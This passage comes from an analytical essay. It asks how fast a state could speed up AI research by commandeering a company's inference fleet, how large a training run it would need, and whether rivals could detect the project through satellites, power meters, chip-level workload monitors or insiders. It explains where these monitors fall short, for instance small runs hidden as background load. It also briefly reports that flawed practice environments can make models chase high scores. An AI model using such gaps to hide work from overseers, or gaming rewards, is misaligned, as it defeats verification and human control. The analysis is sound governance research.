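Estimates of r can be too high because, in the past, companies discovered a method and then greatly increased the size of their training runs, which increased the method's benefit. Crediting the whole benefit to the discovery overstates what the same research would achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

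Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and the size of their runs changes little in that time. In another invented example, new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient when measured at the new model's size, but 2.5 times at the old model's size. Counted in doublings, the second figure is about a quarter lower. A correction that large would reduce Forethought's median r from 1.2 to about 0.9, which is enough to turn accelerating progress into a burst that fades. Companies haven't published the data needed to tell whether the true correction is smaller, and Davidson asks them to do so.

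Davidson's reply also concerns a company that can still train at full size. A state that hides its training would have to rely on small tests. In the mixture-of-experts example, those tests would show a gain of only 10 percent, and its researchers might discard a method that would have made a large run four times as efficient. They might also keep methods that work only in small models, as in Anthropic's April experiment.

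The usual remedy is to test a method at several small sizes and see whether its advantage grows with size. A fleet has enough researchers to do this carefully for thousands of methods. But forecasts from these tests become less reliable the further they extend beyond the largest size tested, and without a large training run the state can't find out which ones were wrong.

### Waiting for results

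Even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for an experiment to finish before building on its results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. A cycle might take months if the improvement is a better way to train a large model, or seconds if it is a better scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and takes actions.

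Suppose a project wants a 36-fold gain in six months. If each round of experiments takes two weeks, the project has time for 13 rounds, and each must improve the software by 32 percent on average. If a round takes one day, the project has time for about 180 rounds and needs an average gain of only 2 percent from each. Running more copies of the model lets the project test more ideas in each round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

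The paper proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero, which it describes as highly unlikely. This rules out the most extreme predictions of the standard model, but not dangerous progress. If research went ten times as fast and never accelerated further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Forethought expects AI researchers to shorten the wait for results by making experiments and training runs more efficient. Agents can also stop failing experiments early and prepare the next ones while they wait. Waiting slows a state less if it stays with small models, which train in hours or days. However, the gains from the shortest loops are limited. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold while its weights stay fixed would improve somewhat but not take off.

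### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into one test. They calculate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying how strongly better software improves the models by how strongly better models speed up software research. If the loop's strength outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates with no additional people or chips.

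To apply the test, they measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents arrived. The feedback loop therefore appears too weak to sustain acceleration now, but it has been getting stronger.

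Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more skeptical, arguing that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that large increases in AI activity have produced small increases in useful work, and that companies need more and more resources just to keep up their pace. Naam thinks full automation wouldn't change this, because automated researchers would face the same diminishing returns.

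Part of Naam's case in September 2026 was that nobody could see an acceleration, but METR reported one in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR as having found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Two METR researchers who had helped write the economics paper considered what might slow progress in an earlier note on it (METR, 2026), including shortages of data, experiments and training compute. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

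Still, a doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. Forecasters disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Patel's own view changed within three months, and Patel now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

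This dispute matters less for a state that runs only existing models. Its fleet may discover excellent training methods, but without a new model, those methods don't make the agents doing the research any smarter. Faster inference code and better scaffolds still improve the workforce somewhat, and in the small-run case the state can also adjust its model with modest amounts of training. Beyond these gains, the state gets an initial burst of progress from its larger workforce, and r has little effect until the state trains a successor.

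### Dividing the fleet

Models of a software intelligence explosion usually hold experiment compute fixed while the number of AI researchers grows. A state with a commandeered fleet must choose whether each chip runs researchers or experiments, since it can't run both at once.

In the earlier example, a company uses a tenth of its chips for research agents and half for customers. Suppose the other 40 percent run experiments and training. The table compares the pace of research for several ways a state could divide the customers' chips after taking them, both under the formula with both exponents at 0.5 and under strict complements. It assumes that agents do all the research, that their work doesn't overlap, and that the company's original division left neither the agents nor the chips for experiments idle.

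| Use of the customers' chips | Agents | Experiment compute | Pace under the formula | Pace under strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to agents | 6 times | unchanged | 2.4 times | unchanged |
| All to experiments | unchanged | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | unchanged |
| Equal shares of all chips for agents and experiments | 5 times | 1.25 times | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Same proportions as before | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

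The best division of the chips makes research 2.5 times as fast under the formula and twice as fast under strict complements. The compute-bottleneck debate therefore makes little difference to the gain from one company's fleet if the state divides the chips sensibly, but a large difference if the state devotes the whole fleet to running as many agents as possible.

Both figures are probably too high for today's models. People still choose the research directions, and adding chips doesn't increase the number of people who can do this. The state would also have to use its experiment chips for small tests. It could run a great many, since it would no longer need those chips for large runs, but it would give up the experiments that show whether a method works at full size.

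Taking over more companies would help more. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together had seven times as many chips as OpenAI's research half. Seven times the agents and experiment compute would make research seven times as fast if no work overlapped, or 2.6 times as fast if overlap halved the exponents on both agents and compute.

### How many months?

A rough estimate for the small-run case assumes that software efficiency used to grow sixfold a year, that β is 0.5, and that neither the chips nor the AI workforce improves during the project. A sixfold gain then equals one year of software progress at the old pace. A 36-fold gain equals two years, or roughly one year of overall AI progress if software contributes half.

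The starting pace depends on what the state controls. If it has a leading developer's staff and newest models, software research is already going about 2.5 times as fast as it used to, by Cotra's reasoning. If extra agents running on the customers' chips double that, the pace is five times the old one. If they add only 20 percent, as Naam's figures imply, it is three times.

| What the state has | Pace of research compared with the old pace | Time to a sixfold gain | Time to a 36-fold gain |
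|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace researchers, giving 100 times the labor | 10 times | 1.9 months | 6.7 months |
| A leading developer, with customers' chips doubling its pace | 5 times | 3.9 months | 13 months |
| A leading developer, with extra agents adding little | 3 times | 6.5 months | 22 months |
| Chips and a downloadable model, with few experts | no faster | 19 months | 67 months |

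The last row is generous because it assumes a newcomer would match the pace a leading company had before AI sped up its work. The table also doesn't apply to the unchanged-weights case, in which the state can't test training methods even on small models. In that case, the fleet could improve only the tools and organization around the existing model and the model's code, which is already well optimized, so gains as large as those in the table are unlikely.

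The longer times are much less certain than the shorter ones. At five times the old pace, a sixfold gain takes about four months if r is 1 and nine months if r is 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range. A 36-fold gain takes 13 months if r is 1 and nearly eight years if r is 0.4.

Improvements that work in small tests but fail at full size would delay the state further. If only half of the doublings found in small tests carry over to a large model, the state needs a 36-fold gain in its tests to get a sixfold gain in the large model. The last column shows the times for this case.

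A state that stopped improving its workforce could also lose ground to competitors. Suppose another leading developer sustains software research at 2.5 times the old pace by training better models and adding chips. The state starts out twice as fast but slows down as new ideas become harder to find, and the other developer's software overtakes it after about seven months. The route is therefore most attractive during a pause, when rivals have also agreed not to train new models.

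With a leading developer's cooperation and today's models, software progress that used to take a year would take about 4 to 7 months if gains in small tests hold at full size. If half of the gains are lost at full size, it would take 13 to 22 months. Fully automated research would shorten this to about 2 months in the first case and 7 months in the second.

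## How large a training run would still be needed?

The state benefits from better training methods only if it uses them in a training run. That run could be tiny or enormous, depending mostly on whether the state wants to improve an existing model, match today's best model from scratch, or go far beyond it.

### Which discoveries need training

Faster inference code and better tools, checkers and shared notes make the existing model more useful immediately. Engineers can also round the weights to fewer digits so that more copies fit in memory. This takes no training and usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

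How much a model gains from longer reasoning depends partly on its training. Tillman (2026) points out in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that many of the most effective ways to use more inference are skills a model learns during training. Some models benefit from extra computation only up to the largest amount they used on a task in training, while others keep improving well past it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. If the state's model lacks this ability, longer reasoning soon stops helping. Tillman expects better handling of long contexts and better coordination among agents to raise this limit, and a state could work on some of these improvements without any training.

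| Discovery | Does it help the existing model at once? | Training needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster inference code | Yes | None |
| Better tools, checkers and agent software | Yes | None |
| Better training data | No | Further training of the existing model |
| New practice tasks with automatic grading | No | Further training of the existing model |
| A new model design | No | Usually a new model, trained from the beginning |

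A state can train an existing model further because the model's weights are a useful starting point. A new design usually arranges the weights differently, so training has to start from scratch.

Better data may improve models more than better training recipes do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public model recipes and public collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If large models follow the same pattern, much of what the fleet discovers could improve the model the state already has. But the biggest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run, and some recipes help only at large scale. Good data also probably adds less to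 a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens than to a new one.

### Getting the fleet's work into the weights

The fleet could write training text quickly. Ord uses 10^13 tokens as a rough figure for the training data of a model like GPT-4. Four million copies writing 40 tokens per second, the low end of the earlier worked example, would produce that much in 17 hours. If a checker kept only 1 token in 100, collecting that much would take 72 days.

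Selecting good text is the harder part. According to Ord, the web still holds about 30 times as much unused text as a GPT-4-level run needs, so the shortage is of good text. Automatic tests can identify good text in mathematics and programming. For essays, Ord suggests writing many, editing them over several rounds and keeping those that score best for originality, insight and freedom from detectable errors. The fleet could also grade existing human writing and discard the worst.

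Mistakes that pass the checker enter the training data. In the earlier example of a very hard problem, ten wrong answers passed for every correct one. An expert could sort through eleven candidates, but training on millions of answers in that ratio would teach the model mostly errors. Synthetic data is therefore safest for problems the model already solves fairly often. It can make the model faster and more reliable on those problems, but it does less to help the model solve harder ones unless the checker is nearly perfect.

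Distillation can take very little computation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to write about 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open models to imitate them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 73 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47 percent when it was trained with extensive reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and training went through them twice, distilling the 32-billion-weight model took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the computation that went into R1. The smaller model was still weaker than R1, however. Distillation can produce a model better than any existing one only if the new model learns from a system that is also better, such as an existing model using far more inference than usual.

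Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at practice tasks, can greatly improve the model without new pre-training. The evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares models' pre-training loss with their overall ability. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and lower is better. Ability is the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figures below in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Losses are comparable only within one company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text.

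| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score of OpenAI's models rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. By comparison, the score of Anthropic's best released model rose 9.5 points between June and November 2026. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. These figures don't show how much computation the reinforcement learning took. Today's models have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, while the early ones had little, so the same effort would probably add less now.

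Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, because the chips must also work backward through the calculation to find how to change each weight. Suppose generation runs at 10 percent of the chips' top speed and training at 40 percent. If the project trains on every token it generates, generation takes 57 percent of the chip time. If it trains on only a quarter of them, that share rises to 84 percent. A state could leave the generation to its inference fleet, update the weights on a much smaller group of closely linked chips and send the new weights back to the fleet.

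The fleet could also build the practice tasks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the usual method at one supplier, where an engineer spends a week on each set of tasks to correct one observed failure. A fleet doing the work of 100,000 engineers could in principle produce 100,000 sets a week. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that heavy training can magnify the effect of a mistake in just one of the thousands of practice environments Anthropic uses, and produce a model that chases high scores or behaves badly in other ways. A rushed project would probably make many such mistakes.

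### Learning from search, as AlphaGo Zero did

A state could combine these methods in a loop. It would give a model extra inference so that it performed better than usual (amplification), train the model to perform that well without the extra inference (distillation), and then repeat both steps with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way.

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights. For any position, its network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program then followed possible moves and replies, running the network thousands of times before choosing a move. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, training brought the network's move estimates closer to the search program's choices, and its predicted winners closer to the actual results. The improved network then guided a stronger search in the next round.

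The program studied no human games. After 36 hours it had surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It played 4.9 million games against itself, which makes 196 rounds of 25,000 games. (Ord gives 1,960, an arithmetic error.) Search alone would have achieved little, since a search guided by random weights plays badly. The program became strong because each round of training stored some of the search's results in the weights.

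A similar loop for a language model might not need much computation. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and each round trains it on 10 billion tokens of checked work. One round takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and 196 rounds take about 1.2 × 10^24. Time could be a bigger constraint than computation. At 40 tokens per second, an attempt of a million tokens takes seven hours, so 196 rounds of such attempts would take about two months.

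It's much less certain that a language model would keep improving for that long. AlphaGo Zero never learned from a false result, as a language model can when its grader is faulty. It also always had an opponent of its own strength, which kept the practice at a useful level of difficulty. A language model needs a constant supply of new problems that are hard enough to teach it something but easy enough for it to solve sometimes. Ord adds that the gains might level off early, that each round might require a larger model, or that engineers might need years to make the loop work. The loop might also work only in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Even AlphaGo Zero leveled off after 40 days, when its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the moves its search would select.

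### Skills that are hard to practice

Reed argues that AI companies have neither the data nor a reliable way to grade a model's practice for most skills. Models learn programming well partly because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice instead. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion, for example, but isn't great at playing it. Reed argues that learning more from each example wouldn't fix this, because in most cases the relevant examples don't exist.

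Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Researchers inside a data center may be unable to tell whether practice on a simulated task improves performance on the real one. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can calculate in advance what millions of customers will prefer or how an enemy will respond to a new weapon.

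This objection is especially strong for a state that cuts off a fleet's customers, because the state also loses their steady supply of real tasks and complaints. But governments have data that AI companies lack, including records of weapons tests, military exercises and intelligence work. One of Reed's examples of missing data is which drone design would most help Ukraine's war effort, and Ukraine's forces can answer at least part of that question. Reed is also arguing against superintelligence arriving rapidly in every field, and the argument is weaker for code, mathematics and the parts of AI research that a program can score.

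### Working out the size of the run

Suppose that training a leading model from scratch takes 10^26 FLOP. A project that needs only a fraction as much computation for the same result can shrink the run accordingly:

size of run = 10^26 ÷ gain in training efficiency

Each chip in the table sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. After a hundredfold gain, the training run would need 10^24 operations, which these chips would complete in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

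| Efficiency gain | Size of run | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 96,000 |
| 5-fold | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 58 days | 19,000 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 9,600 |
| 100-fold | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 960 |

Without any efficiency gain, a 30-day training run would take about 11 percent of the chips OpenAI used to serve customers at the end of 2025, and a hundredfold gain would reduce that to about 0.1 percent.

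A hundredfold efficiency gain at 10^26 FLOP may be smaller in a smaller run. Suppose the state combined several methods that together gave a hundredfold gain at 10^26 FLOP, and that their benefit depended on the size of the run as much as that of mixture of experts does in Davidson's hypothetical example. Matching the original model would then take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^24. That would take 10,000 chips nine days instead of three, which is still a small run.

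Estimates of how quickly such gains arrive vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, ordinary progress would produce a hundredfold gain in a little over two and a half years. Patel and Han's results imply only a 1.9-fold improvement a year, so the same gain would take about seven years. Their rate probably understates progress at the leading companies because it comes from public methods tested on small models. Under the earlier assumptions, a state with a leading developer's cooperation might use its fleet to find a tenfold gain in six months and a hundredfold gain in two years.

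Models are also getting smaller. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found, in data on more than 5,000 open models, that the size needed for one level of performance fell about tenfold in a year. A fleet could run more copies of a smaller model, but smaller models don't necessarily need less training, because developers often train them on more data or distill them from a large model. Puri's benchmarks are fairly old, and some developers may have tuned their models to them.

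The table covers only what it would take to match a model that already exists. Suppose a state wanted a model that would take 10^28 FLOP to train with current methods, a hundred times as much as the assumed frontier. A hundredfold efficiency gain would reduce that run to 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 96,000 chips for a month.

The final run is also only part of a project's training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the tests before one large run now use as much computation as training a whole model did 18 months earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*.

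### Anthropic's figures for its own models

The assumed 10^26 FLOP may be too high. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

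Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of progress. Kaplan thinks that as AI speeds up research, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. 机器之心 reports that computing power would still be perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

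A run of 10^26 FLOP is already a small part of a leading company's spending on computing. It takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed in the table, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent only $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

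backslashN argues that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would make better algorithms public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less computation than the plan assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's authors expected, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

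Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replies that a claim about "most" of the models is compatible with the strongest ones having used more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that matching it with today's methods would take about a third of that, or 10^26 FLOP. Matching the stronger Fable 5.2 would then take more. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by continuing to train Fable 5. If so, further training of an existing model contributed to the 9.5-point gain between June and November.

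Nesov's point is fair, because Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, but it changes the estimate by only a factor of three. If a state has to match a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the run would take 87 days on 10,000 chips after a tenfold gain, or nine days after a hundredfold gain. Computing power still limits a small secret project that has to discover the methods for itself. It's a much weaker limit on a state that has a large fleet for research or can read the methods in a public journal.

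### Which capabilities require a run?

A state seeking a powerful cyber capability might not need any further training, given what existing models achieved in Anthropic's cryptography research and AISI's cyber tests. In that case, even the strictest limit on training runs wouldn't prevent this kind of breakout. For new sensors or missiles, further training could help with the design but wouldn't replace the physical tests.

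Fully automated AI research probably requires some training, because better tools alone seem unlikely to replace the people who still choose research directions and judge results. The state could train an existing model in those skills through reinforcement learning, at least where it could grade the results. The rough calculation for 196 rounds of practice came to about 10^24 FLOP, or about 1,200 chips running for a month, plus a larger amount of compute for inference. A rival looking only for unusually large runs would probably miss this training.

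Superintelligence would almost certainly require new weights. A hundredfold efficiency gain would let a state match today's best models with a hundredth of the compute, but those models are not superintelligent, and nobody knows how much more training superintelligence would take. If it took a hundred times the training of today's best models, the final run would still need nearly a hundred thousand closely linked chips for a month, even with the efficiency gain. A rival would have a much better chance of noticing a run of that size. The state could avoid such a run if it could reach the same goal through a long series of small improvements to an existing model.

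## Would a rival notice in time, and could it stop the project?

To stop a breakout, a rival would first have to distinguish it from an AI company's normal operations. The same chips would be doing much the same arithmetic. The main difference would be that the models were working on the project's AI research instead of customers' requests, which is hard to see from outside.

### Satellites and electricity use

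*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. These sites are recognizable mainly by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's AI chips, although it looked only for the largest sites. Ownership is easier to trace, and Epoch matched 78 percent of the world's AI chips to a company.

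A rival can know where a data center is without knowing what it is doing. According to MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Infrared images can show that a site is operating, because chips that run constantly may keep it within a narrow temperature range all day. Both methods could help a rival find a secret facility, but they would add little about a commercial fleet, since everyone already knows it exists and is running.

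Electricity use is only slightly more informative. Training and inference need comparable amounts of power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), but the pattern differs. Training makes thousands of chips peak together, which leaves only about 3 percent of power capacity to spare, compared with about 21 percent for inference, according to measurements cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). Power readings might therefore reveal a switch from customer service to a large training run, but a switch to research agents would not change the pattern in this way, because serving customers and running agents are both inference.

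The daily cycle of power use might change, however. Customers ask more questions at some hours than at others, while research agents can work around the clock. A fleet that moved to research might therefore draw power more steadily, which a grid operator could see. But the change would be small if the fleet was already busy, and companies have ordinary reasons to fill quiet hours with other work.

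### Measuring what the chips are doing

Better instruments can identify training with some confidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 open models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognizable mainly because updating the model's weights causes a brief dip in power.

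*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested continuous monitoring in a related experiment. Kimpson recorded the supply current of a chip doing permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling), and the monitor then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, and inspectors could look for alarms that occur on many chips at once, but the monitor isn't ready for a whole data center.

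Both methods need a probe beside the chip, so a rival could use them only with the operator's permission. A meter on the site's main power supply would be less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and developed a method for finding the rhythm even when it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They have not yet tried it on a real data center.

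The simulation assumes that the main job, whether training or inference, accounts for 90 percent of the AI chips' peak power, and that several small training runs continue in the background either way. Each small run has 1.25 percent of the power, about what 1,200 chips would use at a site with 100,000. In a month, 1,200 chips could complete the 10^24 FLOP of practice estimated earlier for improving an existing model. The method therefore counts the runs on which the small-run case depends as normal background. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concluded in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, that power readings also put only a weak limit on how much computation has taken place.

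None of these experiments compared research inference with customer inference. Telling them apart would probably be much harder than detecting training, because both generate tokens in the same way. Kimpson's monitor could distinguish reading from writing, but that may not separate the two, because research agents and customers' programming agents both read a lot. So if the project left the model's weights unchanged, even a probe on every chip might show only that the fleet was doing inference, as the operator would say it was.

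### Customers, networks and people

Customers would notice a complete cutoff within minutes and complain publicly the same day. Slower answers, higher prices or tighter limits would be much weaker evidence, because Anthropic already rations its service at busy times.

A rival could learn more by comparing how much service customers get with how many chips the company has. OpenAI's computing power has been doubling about every six months. If it doubled again while customers got no more service than before, the new chips must have gone to something else. That might be a breakout, or the company might just be using more chips for its own research, as Anthropic does.

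Network traffic would change too, since customers' questions come from outside the data center and research agents mostly exchange messages inside it. But text uses little bandwidth. Suppose 33 million copies each write 40 tokens per second, as in the earlier worked example, and each token takes four bytes. Their output is about 5 gigabytes per second. If prompts are 25 times as long as answers, the total is around one terabit per second, less than a single modern optical fiber can carry. Most of this traffic is encrypted and mixed with other cloud traffic. An intelligence agency with access to the network might notice if the traffic disappeared, but the news could already have reported the cutoff by then.

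A rival could learn most from researchers' movements if the state lacked a leading developer's cooperation. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI, and a government that hired a few hundred of them would leave traces, such as sudden resignations and absences from conferences. If a developer cooperated, its staff could work on the project without changing jobs.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A similar silence in AI would be harder to notice because the leading companies already publish so little. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google was still publishing detailed findings on how training affects capability in 2022. Companies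 have since disclosed very little of this kind. A rival might learn more if a company stopped releasing new models, though companies can delay releases for many reasons.

### Information from inside

Spies and whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose, which external measurements can't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says whistleblower programs could work even if a developer split its project among small clusters of chips. Espionage against AI companies also looks feasible. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that security at leading American developers is far too weak to resist a determined rival state, and that insider threats are a big problem. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese AI companies' executives, lead researchers and computer systems.

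The state would struggle to keep the project secret if it wanted the fleet to work well. By the earlier estimate, a million agents might need 10,000 people to help when they got stuck. Staff at cloud companies would also notice that a large share of their chips had a new user. A project with 200 experts would be easier to keep secret, but they would supervise the agents less well.

Even with good sources, a rival might not know how far the project had got. This kind of progress is much harder to detect than nuclear tests were. METR had inside access to Anthropic and still couldn't rule out a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and a spy would probably see less. Superpowers have misjudged each other's technology before. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the American surprise at Sputnik in 1957 and at DeepSeek's efficient models.

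### Hendrycks's red line

Hendrycks has suggested a red line that does not depend on detecting training. His example, in a post quoted by MIRI, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to "likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". If he is right, a rival could tolerate commercial AI and still have time to act once the research began.

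MIRI's Technical Governance Team objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, because the step from accepted use to a decisive advantage may be very short. It compares the gradual automation of research to "salami slicing" in territorial disputes, where each step an aggressor takes is too small to justify a war.

Drawing the line earlier, at the development of capable models, creates other difficulties. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so a rival would have to object to almost any advance. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. MIRI adds that better tools and agent software can extend a model's abilities considerably after training, as would happen in the unchanged-weights case.

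MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The table applies these conditions to three possible red lines for this route.

| Red line | Could a state gain a destabilizing capability without crossing it? | Could rivals monitor it? | Could they communicate it clearly? |
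|---|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | Yes, a cyber capability and perhaps automated research | Fairly well with meters on site | Yes, as a number of operations |
| Fully automated AI research | Yes, a narrow cyber capability | Mainly through inside sources | Not precisely |
| Taking most of a fleet from customers | Yes, by using chips a company already devotes to research | Well for a complete cutoff, poorly for rationing | Yes |

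Fully automated research best meets the first condition if the feared outcome is superintelligence, which a state would probably not reach without automating research first. It meets that condition less well if the state wants only a code-breaking method, since long reasoning on a narrow problem might find one. It also has trouble with the third condition, because governments would have to specify how much human involvement makes research less than "fully" automated. By August 2026, AI was doing 26 percent of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, so a rival that had drawn its line at 25 percent would have had grounds to attack the company for its ordinary work.

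Hendrycks and Khoja defend drawing an ambiguous line, which can still frighten a government. But if rivals can't see what the fleet is doing, the government may also expect to cross the line unpunished. Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that relying on threats to secure them is circular, because a rival can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see until inspections are in place. The rival would instead have to threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary data centers or sites unrelated to AI, and that would be much closer to blackmail.

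The estimates for today's models favor Hendrycks on timing, because a state with a leading developer's help would need months to make a year's worth of software progress. But MIRI has the better case on visibility, because a rival couldn't tell from the first signs what the fleet is for.

### How much would strikes on the chips delay?

If a rival became convinced, its most drastic option short of a wider war would be to destroy the chips. One simulation estimates how much time this would gain. It assumes that superintelligence requires a certain amount of effective training compute, which counts both the number of operations and the efficiency of the algorithms. It projects when that amount will be reached, using a forecast of worldwide chip growth, data on how the chips are distributed between the United States and China, and a model in which more chips lead to faster algorithmic progress.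 The delay is how much later that date becomes when chips are removed from the forecast.

The simulation starts China with about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power and reduces this to 9 percent by the time of a strike, because it assumes that imports, smuggling and foreign rentals become harder. It also assumes that the country under attack keeps racing and pays to rebuild on its original schedule.

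| Strike | Effect on the date of superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Data centers holding 50 to 90 percent of a country's AI chips | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the lost ones |
| Chip factories only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
| Both together | A similar peak delay, and the strike remains useful for longer |
| Both, followed by destruction of 90 percent of new chips each month | The longest delays |

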